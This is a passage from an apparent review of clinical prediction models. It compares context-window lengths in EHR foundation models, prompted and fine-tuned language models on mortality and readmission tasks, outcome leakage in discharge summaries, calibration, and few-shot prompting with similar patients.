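Mamba with the 16,384-token window had the best average AUROC, 0.807. The previous best model on the benchmark, CLMBR-T-Base, has a window of about 512 tokens and scored 0.777. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so the 0.030 gain can't be attributed to window length alone.

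The averages below come from the published scores for the three task groups, weighted by the number of tasks in each.

| Window | GPT | Llama | Mamba | Hyena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.793 | 0.789 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.785 | 0.795 |
| 2,048 | 0.800 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 4,096 | 0.794 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 0.797 |
| 8,192 | – | – | 0.800 | 0.766 |
| 16,384 | – | – | 0.807 | 0.732 |

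With a window of 512 tokens, GPT and Llama beat the earlier model by 0.016 and 0.012, so around half of the headline gain did not require a longer window.

Mamba's score rose by about 0.022 as the window grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and most of that gain came by 4,096. Llama scored 0.008 higher at 4,096 tokens than at 512, but its score at 2,048 was slightly higher still. GPT's score fell, rose and fell again as the window grew. The team trained one model for each combination of architecture and window, so these swings of 0.01 or more give a rough idea of how much a score can move for reasons other than length. Mamba's gain of 0.005 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens is smaller than those swings.

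The way GPT represents position may cause part of its trouble. The original design learns a separate embedding for each position in the window, and the GPT models with longer windows made erratic predictions at some late positions. These mostly went away when the team switched to Llama's method, which encodes the distance between tokens.

Hyena got much worse beyond 4,096 tokens and ended well below the earlier model, even though its longest input contained everything in the shorter ones. Wornow and colleagues do not identify the cause. Hyena weights events partly by how many positions back they are. In a patient record, the same number of positions can span an hour or several years, which may make those weights hard to learn.

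### Which predictions improved

The average also hides large differences between the task groups.

| Task group | GPT, 512 tokens | Mamba, 1,024 tokens | Mamba, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outcomes | 0.830 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
| Laboratory results | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.855 |
| New diagnoses | 0.730 | 0.725 | 0.756 |

For hospital outcomes, GPT with a window of 512 events did as well as Mamba with up to 16,384. On readmission, Mamba with its longest window beat CLMBR-T-Base by 0.005 (95% confidence interval −0.008 to 0.017), while Llama with a window of 512 beat CLMBR-T-Base by 0.012. The last few hundred events before the prediction probably cover much of the current hospital stay, and older history seems to add little to predictions of these outcomes.

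A longer history should be more useful for predicting new diagnoses, since risk factors can appear years in advance. The scores did rise, but they are based on few positive cases. For celiac disease, the test set has only 21 positive examples, from 13 patients. The Mamba model with the longest window beat CLMBR-T-Base by 0.194 on this task, which accounts for about 0.014 of its average gain of 0.030. Llama beat CLMBR-T-Base by more, 0.227, with a window of only 512 events, so window length can't be the main reason for the gain on celiac disease.

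The low-sodium results are better evidence that a longer window helps, because the test set contains thousands of abnormal results. Mamba's lead over CLMBR-T-Base rose from 0.014 with 1,024 tokens to 0.066 with 4,096 and 0.070 with 16,384. Llama scored 0.010 below CLMBR-T-Base with 512 tokens and 0.036 above it with 4,096. Longer windows may help because they include more of the patient's earlier sodium results, which show their usual level.

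The benefit of a longer window also depended on how the team obtained the probability. In a zero-shot test, the models generated 20 possible continuations of each record, and the team used the share containing the event as its probability. Mamba's AUROC for readmission fell from 0.720 with the 1,024-token window to 0.643 with the 16,384-token window, and its AUROC for new hypertension fell from 0.660 to 0.563. For heart attacks, both versions were close to chance. The extra history seems to have helped only after a classifier had learned from known outcomes which parts of the embedding mattered.

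### Repeated codes, irregular gaps and later events

Medical records differ from ordinary text in ways that could make a long input harder to use. Wornow and colleagues measured three of them.

The first is repeated codes, the structured counterpart of copied text in notes. The team measured repetition as the share of distinct codes in a record that appear more than once. In the record "hypertension, glucose test, hypertension, chest X-ray, hypertension, glucose test", two of the three distinct codes repeat, so the rate is 2/3. Of the four distinct pairs of neighbouring codes, only "hypertension, glucose test" occurs twice, so the rate for pairs is 1/4. For sequences of three or four, the rate is far higher in patient records than in Wikipedia articles.

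The measure is crude because it treats a code that appears twice the same as one that appears 200 times. It also can't distinguish a diagnosis that staff re-enter for billing from a blood test that doctors repeat because the patient is unstable, a limitation that Wornow and colleagues acknowledge.

The second property is uneven time gaps, which the team measured as the standard deviation of the time between consecutive events. For most patients, this standard deviation was between about 115 days and 3.2 years.

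To see how the two properties affect predictions, the team divided the test patients for each task into four equal groups, from least to most repetitive, and again from least to most irregular. They compared average Brier scores (lower is better) instead of AUROC, which was undefined in groups where every patient had the same outcome.

| Property and model | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
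|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition: Mamba, 1,024 | 0.0644 | 0.0737 | 0.0744 | 0.0790 |
| Repetition: Mamba, 16,384 | 0.0605 | 0.0670 | 0.0700 | 0.0746 |
| Repetition: Llama, 512 | 0.0640 | 0.0710 | 0.0743 | 0.0792 |
| Repetition: Llama, 4,096 | 0.0627 | 0.0687 | 0.0721 | 0.0770 |
| Irregularity: Mamba, 1,024 | 0.0693 | 0.0729 | 0.0731 | 0.0764 |
| Irregularity: Mamba, 16,384 | 0.0641 | 0.0678 | 0.0679 | 0.0723 |
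| Irregularity: Llama, 512 | 0.0694 | 0.0730 | 0.0713 | 0.0749 |
| Irregularity: Llama, 4,096 | 0.0664 | 0.0705 | 0.0694 | 0.0740 |

Scores get worse as records become more repetitive or irregular. For CLMBR-T-Base, the Brier score was 24% higher in the most repetitive quarter of patients than in the least repetitive, and 14% higher in the most irregular quarter than in the least irregular. But if patients with repetitive records are sicker and have the predicted outcomes more often, their scores would be worse even with equally good predictions. Comparing two window lengths within the same quarter avoids this problem.

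On that comparison, the longer window helped both Mamba and Llama in every quarter. This is a weaker result than Wornow and colleagues' conclusion that long-window models are more robust to repetition and irregularity. Mamba's longer window lowered the Brier score by about 6% in both the least and the most repetitive quarters, so the gap between those quarters stayed much the same. Llama improved by 4% in the most regular quarter but by only 1% in the most irregular, which was the hardest to predict, and that 1% difference was not statistically significant. GPT gained almost nothing from a longer window in any quarter, and Hyena's longest version did worse in all of them.

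The third property is that later events are harder to predict. The team measured this with perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. If a model gives each event that occurs a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. In a sample of 20,000 patients, perplexity rose over the course of the record, whereas in ordinary text it tends to fall because earlier words narrow down what can follow. Mamba and Llama still had lower perplexity with longer windows than with shorter ones, especially late in the record.

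Wornow and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because disease becomes more varied as people age. That may be part of the reason, but the rise begins within the first hundred events, which for some patients cover only one hospital stay. The mix of patients also changes, because half of them have no more than about 121 events. The figures for later positions therefore come only from people with long records, who tend to be sicker and may be harder to predict from the start.

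The team also inserted tokens marking the time between visits, such as one for a two-month gap. Average scores fell slightly.

All these results come from structured data, so they can't show what a longer window would add for a model that reads notes. The models also learned from one centre's records, so the gains might differ at a hospital that codes care differently.

### A heart failure study with windows of 128 to 512

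In *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested much shorter windows on patients from six hospital sites in western Sweden. They followed 42,820 adults from their first hospital diagnosis of heart failure. At discharge, the models predicted death and "clinical instability" over the next year. Clinical instability means an apparently unplanned return to hospital for at least 48 hours that met certain criteria for heart failure care. Death occurred in 24.8% of patients and clinical instability in 39.7%.

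The team compared windows of 128, 256 and 512 events across six architectures and three model sizes, the largest with about 34 million parameters. The main measure was AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of a model's alarms are correct as it detects more of the cases. A model that guesses at random scores about the same as the outcome's rate in the data, which was 0.248 for death and 0.397 for instability.

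| Model, 512-event window | Instability (AUPRC) | Death (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on code counts | 0.519 | 0.525 |
| BERT | 0.535 | 0.540 |
| Mamba | 0.543 | 0.559 |
| Llama | 0.555 | 0.574 |

The largest Llama model with the longest window predicted both outcomes best. For the smallest models, doubling the window from 128 to 256 events helped more than increasing model size. Medium-sized Llama and Mamba models with 256-event windows performed almost as well as the largest versions, so a hospital with limited computing power might do better to use a longer window than a larger model.

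Architecture mattered at least as much as length. The smallest Llama, with 128 events, beat nearly every version of BERT and two related models at any window. Llama's lead over Mamba also agrees with the Stanford result at 1,024 tokens, though Mamba was ahead there at 4,096.

The Swedish study can't show whether 512 events are enough in general, because few of its patients had more. The median record had 153 events, and three quarters had no more than 324. A 128-event window truncated more than half of the records, while a 512-event window truncated fewer than a quarter. The team had left out outpatient visits, which made the records shorter.

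The 512-event window covered much more time than the 128-event window for patients with longer histories. For three quarters of patients, the input covered at most 46 days with 128 events and at most 542 days with 512. A single busy admission can fill a short window with blood pressure readings and drug doses, leaving no room for records from the previous year.

Dippel and colleagues also tried compressing the record instead of extending the window. They averaged repeated measurements within each hospital day, which cut the median record from 153 events to 112 and left more room for older history. For Llama, AUPRC rose from 0.574 to 0.582 for predicting death and fell from 0.555 to 0.549 for predicting instability. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases, so it's unclear whether daily averages are better. They seem to lose little predictive information, although they can hide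 a brief fall in blood pressure.

### General language models as record encoders

The models in both studies read medical codes from a fixed vocabulary. Hegselmann and colleagues instead turned the codes into words and gave them to general language models that produce embeddings. Each record became a plain list, limited to 8,192 text tokens, with lines such as "Pulse rate: 121" and "Chest x-ray". As in the Stanford study, a logistic regression on the embedding made the prediction.

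Writing out a code as text takes several tokens, so 8,192 text tokens hold far fewer events than 8,192 coded tokens. To save space, the team kept only the most recent occurrence of each code. This removes the repetition that Wornow and colleagues measured, but also any trends. For example, a rise in creatinine from 0.8 to 1.2 would appear only as 1.2.

Keeping the first occurrence of each code instead of the latest lowered average AUROC on EHRSHOT from 0.769 to 0.721, and from 0.842 to 0.715 for laboratory results. Adding dates and times to the list did not help, which fits the Stanford result with time tokens.

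The best language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, matched CLMBR-T-Base with an average score of 0.769. (CLMBR-T-Base scored 0.777 in the Stanford study, but the average here includes a fifteenth task, on chest X-rays, and gives each task group equal weight.) Qwen3 has 8 billion parameters, compared with 141 million for CLMBR-T-Base. On the same eight processors, Qwen3 took almost 22 hours to encode the benchmark, while CLMBR-T-Base took about six minutes.

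In return, the larger model can process any code that has a written description. When the team moved to UK Biobank, a research database with records on about half a million British volunteers, only 16% of the codes had a match in CLMBR-T-Base's vocabulary. Those codes accounted for 25% of the recorded events. The other three quarters never reached the model, a larger loss than many truncation rules cause. Qwen3 scored 0.751 on this dataset and CLMBR-T-Base scored 0.736. When Qwen3 was restricted to the same codes, its score fell to 0.743, so the missing vocabulary explains about half of the difference.

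Hegselmann and colleagues then varied the input length from 512 to 8,192 text tokens. Qwen3 did best with 4,096. An older Qwen model did best with 2,048 and a Llama-based model with 1,024 to 2,048, and both got much worse at 8,192. All three models can accept at least 32,000 tokens, which suggests that models have difficulty using even text that fits in the window.

Limiting the history by time gave similar results. Qwen3 did best with the last year of events, the older Qwen model with the last month, and the Llama-based model with the last week. The last hour alone was too short for all of them.

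The team's simplest model had no token window. It counted how often each code and its broader categories appeared in the patient's whole history, split the counts into four periods by how long ago the events occurred, and passed them to a set of decision trees. It averaged 0.777, slightly above both Qwen3 and CLMBR-T-Base. On the 14 tasks that Wornow and colleagues used, its published group scores give an average of 0.802, the same as Mamba with 4,096 tokens and 0.005 below Mamba with 16,384. The two teams tested these models separately, but their averages for CLMBR-T-Base agree on those 14 tasks, so the comparison is probably fair.

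The counts did worse than the embeddings when there were only a few labelled patients to train on. But with the full training set, the count-based model kept improving as the histories got longer, while the language models levelled off or declined. The older events therefore contained useful information that the language models' embeddings did not capture.

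## ClinicRealm, prompted models against trained ones

Unlike classifiers built on embeddings or code counts, zero-shot prompting doesn't need past patients with known outcomes, which makes it attractive to a hospital that has few records or faces a new disease. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted and trained models on the same test patients. It included 15 generative models, 5 BERT-type encoders and 11 conventional methods, such as decision trees and neural networks designed for structured records.

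The generative models range from GPT-2, released in 2019, to OpenAI's GPT-5 and the Chinese open models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The team only prompted the largest models, asking them for reasoning and then a prediction, but also fine-tuned some of the smaller ones. When a model gave no usable answer, the team recorded a probability of 0.5, so unreliable models scored lower.

### Predicting death from the first day's notes

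For each MIMIC-III admission, the team joined the first 24 hours of physician and nursing notes in time order. The models estimated the patient's chance of dying in hospital from these notes.

| Model | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Zero-shot prompt | 0.908 |
| GPT-5 | Zero-shot prompt | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | Zero-shot prompt | 0.884 |
| GatorTron | Fine-tuned | 0.880 |

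GatorTron, the best fine-tuned encoder, had an advantage because its pretraining data included MIMIC-III notes. Zhu and colleagues conclude that leading prompted models now clearly outperform fine-tuned encoders on clinical notes.

The evidence for that is thin, because the test set has only 200 patients, of whom 20 died. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives 3,600 pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked about 100 more of them correctly than GatorTron. Each patient who died appears in 180 pairs, so a different score for just one of these patients could close the gap.

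The prompted models could also read more text, up to 8,192 tokens compared with 512 for the fine-tuned models. About two average nursing notes fit in 512 tokens, so GatorTron probably missed most of the day's text. Clinical-Longformer was limited to 512 tokens too, although it can read more. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of a longer input.

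### Leakage from discharge summaries

Scores were much higher when the models predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, at 0.979 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.976 for GPT-5. But these summaries recount the whole stay, including how it ended. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the leakage and call the task retrospective document classification.

ClinicRealm deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased" from the notes, but other wording can still reveal a death. An invented summary might end, "After a meeting with the family, the team withdrew the ventilator and gave morphine for comfort." This makes the death clear without using either word.

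Small models' scores also suggest that the task is easy. On the team's results page, *Benchmark Results*, Google's Gemma-3-4B scored 0.966 from a prompt, and DeepSeek-R1, which has well over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 0.976. Fine-tuned GatorTron, which was limited to 512 tokens, scored 0.915. If those tokens came from the start of the summary, as is usual, it would often have missed the passage that describes the death.

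One can tell a forecast from a task like this by checking when staff wrote each part of the input and whether the event had already happened by then. The answers for ClinicRealm's main tasks are below.

| Input | When staff recorded it | Event to predict | Forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-day notes | Within 24 hours of admission | Death in hospital | Yes |
| Discharge summary | After the stay | Death in hospital | No |
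| Structured record of the stay | Up to discharge or death | Death in hospital | No |
| Discharge summary or structured record | By discharge | Readmission within 30 days | Yes, for patients who left alive |

When a note was written matters more than the time it describes. If a man arrives on Monday and dies on Friday, and a doctor writes the summary on Saturday, the opening paragraph may describe Monday, but the doctor chose what to include knowing that the man had died. A prediction made on Tuesday morning can safely use a nurse's note from Monday evening, but not that summary.

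Even with a 24-hour limit, researchers need to check for early deaths, because notes from the first day may describe the death of a patient who dies 20 hours after admission. Other researchers exclude such patients, but ClinicRealm's methods section mentions no such rule.

The readmission task may have a similar problem. Its 200 test patients include the 17 who died in hospital, and 53 of the 200 are labeled as readmitted. The team counts death within 30 days after discharge as a readmission. If the labels treat deaths in hospital the same way, those 17 patients make up about a third of the positive cases, and their summaries reveal the answer.

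That might explain why, on the results page, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 0.876 for readmission and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.582. A model that answers the question literally would give a dead patient almost no chance of readmission. If it ranked those 17 patients last, its AUROC could not exceed 36/53, or 0.68, even if it ranked everyone else perfectly. Failed answers, each scored as 0.5, could also have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score.

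### Structured records

On structured records, the models trained on all the available data did best. AdaCare, a neural network designed for patient records, was trained on 8,750 patients and predicted death in MIMIC-IV with an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.813 for GPT-5. For readmission, the best trained model scored 0.825 and GPT-5 scored 0.657.

The input was each day's last value for 17 measurements. For stays longer than a week, the team kept the final seven days and merged everything earlier into one step. This keeps the measurements taken shortly before a death, so AdaCare's 0.943 is not a forecasting score either.

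AdaCare's AUROC fell to 0.800 when it was trained on only ten patients, five of whom had died. GPT-4o scored 0.860 when its prompt included worked examples, and 0.762 with the same prompt but no examples. Zhu and colleagues call the 0.860 result zero-shot, but a prompt with examples is few-shot.

In another dataset, of COVID-19 patients at Tongji Hospital in China, a set of decision trees trained on only ten patients predicted death with an AUROC of 0.994. A prompted model is therefore most useful when labelled patients are scarce and the outcome is hard to predict from a few measurements.

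### Notes and measurements in one prompt

Adding the structured record to the discharge summary made GPT-5's predictions worse.

| Input to GPT-5 | Death (AUROC) | Readmission (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 0.976 | 0.863 |
| Structured record | 0.813 | 0.657 |
| Both | 0.920 | 0.738 |

A plain list of measurements worked best when it came before the note. When the note came first, the measurements had to be written in full sentences or performance dropped. Even with these adjustments, a prompt with both often did no better than the note alone.

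Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model may give too much attention to one part of the prompt, or that the mixed format differs too much from its training text. They also argue that weak signals can dilute strong ones, and recommend that clinicians choose which measurements to include.

Truncation is another possible cause. The structured part could run to several thousand tokens, and in the standard prompt it came before the note. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, a long structured part could push out the end of the note, where the outcome often appears. To test this, one could compare patients whose combined input fits the limit with those whose input doesn't.

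The result for death is also weak evidence about forecasting, because the summary already reveals the outcome and the measurements can add almost nothing. The drop for readmission, from 0.863 to 0.738, is more worrying, though the uncertain labels affect it too.

Models trained to combine the two sources did not show the same loss. The best one predicted death with an AUROC of 0.956, slightly above AdaCare on measurements alone, and matched the best structured model on readmission. Ben Cheikh Larbi and colleagues likewise found that adding measurements improved a fine-tuned model's predictions from admission notes. Training can teach a model how much weight to give each source, which a prompted model has to infer from the instructions.

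Mixed prompts can fail completely in smaller models. *Is Clinical Text Enough?* (2026), a study of mortality in heart failure, found that these prompts produced high recall and very low precision because models often gave every patient the same answer. A Qwen model predicted death for every patient, often with a probability above 0.70.

### How clinicians rated the reasoning

Five clinicians rated the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5. For each combination of task and input, the team drew 25 MIMIC-IV cases and used the best-performing model.

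| Task and input | Accuracy and safety | Reasoning and completeness | Clarity and usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, structured record | 3.41 | 4.14 | 4.03 |
| Readmission, structured record | 3.60 | 4.30 | 4.05 |
| Death, discharge summary | 4.30 | 4.60 | 4.65 |
| Readmission, discharge summary | 2.80 | 3.93 | 3.13 |

Clinicians rated the reasoning about death from discharge summaries highest, but the model only had to explain an outcome already in the text. They rated the reasoning about readmission from the same kind of document lowest, although the best model's AUROC was 0.876. Zhu and colleagues think predicting readmission requires a subtler combination of medical and social factors. The clinicians saw the true outcome before they rated each case, which may have made correct predictions look better reasoned.

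Two clinicians had listed five types of error: factual inconsistency, omission of key information, flawed logic, irrelevant information and inappropriate confidence. Among false positives, the most common was factual inconsistency, such as a wrong laboratory value or a chronic disease the patient did not have. It occurred in 17 of 60 cases. Eight showed inappropriate confidence and two left out key information.

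Zhu and colleagues conclude that factual errors are the main cause of false positives, but 43 of the 60 false positives contained no factual errors, so most need another explanation. The sample contained only one false negative, which is too few to establish the pattern they describe, in which the model identifies the right risk factors but underestimates their combined weight.

Of the 100 sampled cases, 16 had the event, and the models caught 15 of them. But they also flagged 60 of the 84 cases without the event, so only one alarm in five was correct. The models probably assigned risks that were too high overall, which AUROC doesn't measure. ClinicRealm's main results include no measure of calibration.

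### Newer models

Zhu and colleagues ran their generative models in April and September 2025. No one appears to have repeated the first-day comparison on notes with the leading models of late 2026, but several studies have tested newer models on related tasks.

The closest study is by Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*. Their model has 9 billion parameters and runs on a laptop. It calculates a probability from its scores for the possible answers, without writing out any reasoning. They gave it structured MIMIC-IV data available 24 hours after admission, excluded diagnoses coded at discharge, and included only patients who were still in hospital.

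MedJev predicted death with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for decision trees trained on local patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trees learned from at most 1,000 of the more than 265,000 available admissions, a sample that would include about 22 deaths. MedJev had further training on MIMIC-IV notes, possibly including notes about the test patients. Qwen3.5-9B, the general model behind MedJev, scored 0.899 without that training.

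For other outcomes, training on local patients helped more. The decision trees predicted admission from emergency triage with an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.745 for MedJev, and matched MedJev with only about 200 labelled patients. Jiang and colleagues also found that prompted models at NYU predicted death well but the other hospital outcomes poorly. Severe illness looks much the same everywhere, while admission and length of stay also depend on how a hospital works.

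MedJev's probabilities were far too high. It gave patients an average risk of death of 31%, but only 2.6% died. Lee and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local patients with known outcomes:

new *p* = σ(*a* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*)

Here σ converts the result back into a probability. With *a* = 1 and *b* = −3, for example, a prediction of 30% becomes 2% and one of 80% becomes 17%. The order of the patients stays the same, so AUROC does not change.

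With 50 labelled patients, the correction reduced ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03. Giving every patient a risk of zero would produce an ECE of 0.026, so the main results, with an ECE of 0.007, are better evidence that the correction works.

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on patients with five types of cancer. They turned structured facts about each patient into a short description and asked the model how long the patient would survive. For comparison, they trained survival forests, a type of decision-tree model, on the same facts.

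GPT-5.6-Sol often predicted survival time almost as accurately as the trained models, but it was worse at ranking patients by risk for every cancer type in both groups of hospitals. For prostate cancer patients in one group, its average error was smaller (5.5 years against 6.6), but its concordance index, the counterpart of AUROC for survival times, was lower (0.75 against 0.82). A model can estimate how long people with a disease usually live without being able to identify which of two patients is at greater risk.

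Repeated measurements at irregular times also remain difficult. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared prompted GPT-5.1 with GRU-D, a neural network designed for such data. GPT-5.1's AUPRC was 7.0 points lower on one dataset and 47.3 points lower on another. Prompt wording can matter too. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* found substantial variation across prompts when models predicted death after a brain haemorrhage.

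These results support a narrower conclusion than ClinicRealm's. Prompted models can rank patients by risk of death about as well as models trained on small samples. On structured data, they still tend to do worse than models trained for the task. The evidence on notes is less settled, since fine-tuned encoders did better in *CliniBench*.

### Notes and antibiotic resistance

Notes may also lack the facts that a prediction needs. When a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors must choose an antibiotic before they know which bacteria are responsible. In *Use of Large Language Models Does Not Improve Model Performance*, Hixon, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict resistance to two common antibiotics in 29,517 patients at ten US hospitals. Their language models used admission notes.

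| Where the sepsis began | Structured data (AUROC) | Notes (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| In the community | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| In hospital | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Combining the two sources did not significantly improve on structured data alone. Earlier infections and resistant bacteria were among the important structured features, and an admission note may mention them only briefly or not at all. For sepsis that began in hospital, the note was by definition at least two days old, so it could not describe what had happened since.

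The study doesn't directly contradict ClinicRealm, because the study's best language model had 8 billion parameters and the team developed it on the notes instead of prompting a leading general model. But even a stronger model could not recover a laboratory result missing from its input. Hixon and colleagues got their best language-model result with full notes rather than partial ones, which suggests that the amount of text mattered too.

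### Changing one vital sign at a time

A high AUROC does not show which facts a model used. *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by changing one fact in a patient's note and leaving the rest alone. If the heart rate is changed from 89 to 120, for instance, the predicted risk of death should rise.

The study started with 1,001 notes from MIMIC-IV intensive care patients. To reduce leakage, it kept only the sections of discharge summaries with information from the time of admission, such as the medical history and physical examination. It also used a short template version of each note with only vital signs and demographic details. From these it generated 166,731 altered patients and ran eight models without further training.

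| Mortality prediction, average of eight models | Full notes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Risk moved in the expected direction | 67% | 88% |
| Predicted outcome changed | 4% | 22% |

The 67% result is modest, since random changes would go in the expected direction about half the time. The models can apparently interpret an abnormal vital sign, but it affects their predictions less when a full note surrounds it. This is partly reasonable, because the rest of the note is evidence about the patient too. It also means that a low blood pressure reading may not affect the prediction even if it stays in the input.

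Models that responded more sensibly were not necessarily more accurate. On full notes, the predictions of Microsoft's Phi4-14B moved in the expected direction most often, 73% of the time, but it classified only 28% of patients correctly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B classified 88% of patients correctly, and its predictions moved in the expected direction 65% of the time. Accuracy is a poor guide here because only 7% of the patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right 93% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B had the same 93% accuracy on the templates.

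The test's definition of the expected direction is also debatable. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues grade each vital sign by its distance from normal in either direction. They therefore count a rise in systolic blood pressure from 110 to 130 as a deterioration, though few doctors would expect it to make death in intensive care more likely. Blood pressure accounts for 44% of the altered vital signs, so some of the responses counted as wrong may be medically sound.

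The team also changed the age, sex and ethnicity given in patients' notes. Older age led to longer predicted stays, as expected. Changing sex or ethnicity had smaller effects on average, but where the effects were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white patients with otherwise identical notes.

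## Adding similar patients to the prompt

In ClinicRealm, GPT-4o predicted death from structured records better when its prompt included worked examples. A natural next step is to choose examples from patients similar to the current one, as a doctor might recall similar past cases.

This method, called dynamic few-shot prompting, starts with a set of past patients whose outcomes are known. Software converts the notes of each past patient and the new patient into embeddings, then picks the past patients whose embeddings are most similar to the new patient's. The prompt contains their notes and outcomes, followed by the new patient's notes and the question.

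Anil, Srinivas and colleagues proposed the method for cancer patients in 2026. They tested it by predicting whether 503 people with breast cancer would survive beyond five years, and whether 475 people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, would survive beyond 14 months. For glioma, the AUROC of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 0.742 with the patient's full notes alone to 0.813 with five similar patients and all notes summarised. For breast cancer it fell from 0.765 to 0.741, but the change was not statistically significant. A smaller Llama model improved on both cancers, but not significantly.

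Even the glioma result does not show that similarity helped. The second prompt reworded the question, replaced full notes with summaries, and added labelled examples from similar patients. Any of these changes could have caused the gain, and the examples might have helped even if the patients had not been similar.

### Three controls

Zhan, Wang and colleagues tested these changes separately in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. They could not get the original data, so they used 14,164 MIMIC-IV records of patients with one of 11 cancers. All the patients left hospital alive, but 16.1% of the records ended in death within 90 days. This rate ranged from 6.5% for breast cancer to 27.4% for pancreatic cancer. The results below come from a test set of 5,666 records with 912 deaths.

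The model, Qwen3-8B, read the discharge summary and answered "POSITIVE" for likely survival beyond 90 days or "NEGATIVE" for likely death. The risk score was the probability of "NEGATIVE" divided by the combined probability of the two answers. If the model gave "NEGATIVE" a probability of 0.6 and "POSITIVE" 0.2, the score would be 0.75.

The first control replaced the five similar patients with five random ones from the same library. If the method works because of resemblance, similar patients should lead to better predictions than random ones.

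The second control was for differences in wording. The original zero-shot prompt was shorter than the few-shot prompt and did not explain what the two answers meant. Zhan and colleagues therefore made a matched zero-shot prompt by removing the examples, and the two phrases that referred to them, from the few-shot prompt.

For the third control, the team kept the five similar patients but shuffled their outcomes among them. A model that learns which kinds of notes precede death should do worse when the outcomes no longer match the notes.

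| Prompt | Shown before the patient's note | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original zero-shot wording | No examples | 0.828 |
| Matched zero-shot wording | No examples | 0.858 |
| Random examples | Five random patients | 0.809 |
| Similar examples | Five similar patients | 0.818 |
| Shuffled outcomes | The same five, with outcomes shuffled | 0.825 |

The matched prompt without examples ranked patients best. The means do not exactly match the differences below because the means weight every cancer equally, while the differences give more weight to cancers with more precise estimates.

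Prompts with similar examples scored 0.006 higher than prompts with random ones, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.018. The team had decided to call two prompts equivalent if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero, and this one did. They set that margin after seeing early results for three cancers. It is generous, since it is nearly as large as the other effects in the study. The interval is more informative than the equivalence result because it makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely.

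Adding similar patients to the prompt lowered AUROC by 0.034 compared with the matched prompt without examples, and adding random patients lowered it by 0.043. Random patients lowered AUROC for every cancer, and similar patients did so for all but colorectal cancer, where there was no difference.

Changing only the wording of the zero-shot prompt improved the score by 0.025, so using the original prompt as the baseline would have made any few-shot method look better than it was.

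Shuffling the similar patients' outcomes made no detectable difference, but this was a weak test. For 48% of the test records, all five similar patients had the same outcome, nearly always survival, so shuffling left the prompt unchanged.

### Better retrieval, a larger model and shorter notes

The original embedding model may have been poor at finding relevant patients, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger one, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Adding the patients it retrieved worked better than adding random ones, by 0.021, so similarity can matter when the retrieval is good enough. Adding them was still 0.019 worse than using the note alone.

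The performance of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, also fell less. Its mean AUROC was 0.871 without examples, and dropped by 0.013 with random patients and 0.022 with similar ones.

Condensing the discharge summaries came closest to removing the loss. Qwen3-8B shortened each one to at most 250 words, which cut the average few-shot prompt from about 16,000 tokens to 2,500. Prompts with similar examples then did only 0.007 worse than prompts with no examples. No configuration did better with examples than without them.

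Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, and they come from the same family. The larger one lost less performance with similar patients in the prompt, so a leading model might lose even less or improve, but we can't tell from this study.

### Why accuracy rose while ranking fell

Looking only at accuracy would have led to the opposite conclusion. In every row of the table below except the last, a patient counts as predicted to die if the score is at least 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deaths that the model predicted and the share of survivors that it predicted would live.

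| Prompt | Predicted to die | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original zero-shot wording | 69% | 46.9% | 0.66 |
| Matched zero-shot wording | 36% | 75.1% | 0.75 |
| Random examples | 18% | 82.7% | 0.69 |
| Similar examples | 18% | 82.8% | 0.69 |
| Matched wording, fitted threshold | 9% | 86.5% | 0.65 |

About 16% of patients died, but with zero-shot prompts the model predicted far more deaths than that. With the original wording, its predictions were extreme for some cancers. It predicted death for 98% of patients with pancreatic cancer in the development set, a separate group used to refine the methods. Adding example patients to the prompt made the model predict death less often, which removed many false alarms and raised accuracy. Random patients worked just as well as similar ones.

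An invented group of ten patients, two of whom die, shows how accuracy and ranking can move in opposite directions.

| | Note alone | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two who died | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.35 |
| Scores of the eight survivors | 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 |
| AUROC | 15/16 = 0.94 | 13/16 = 0.81 |
| Accuracy, threshold 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
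| Accuracy, threshold 0.95 | 90% | 80% |

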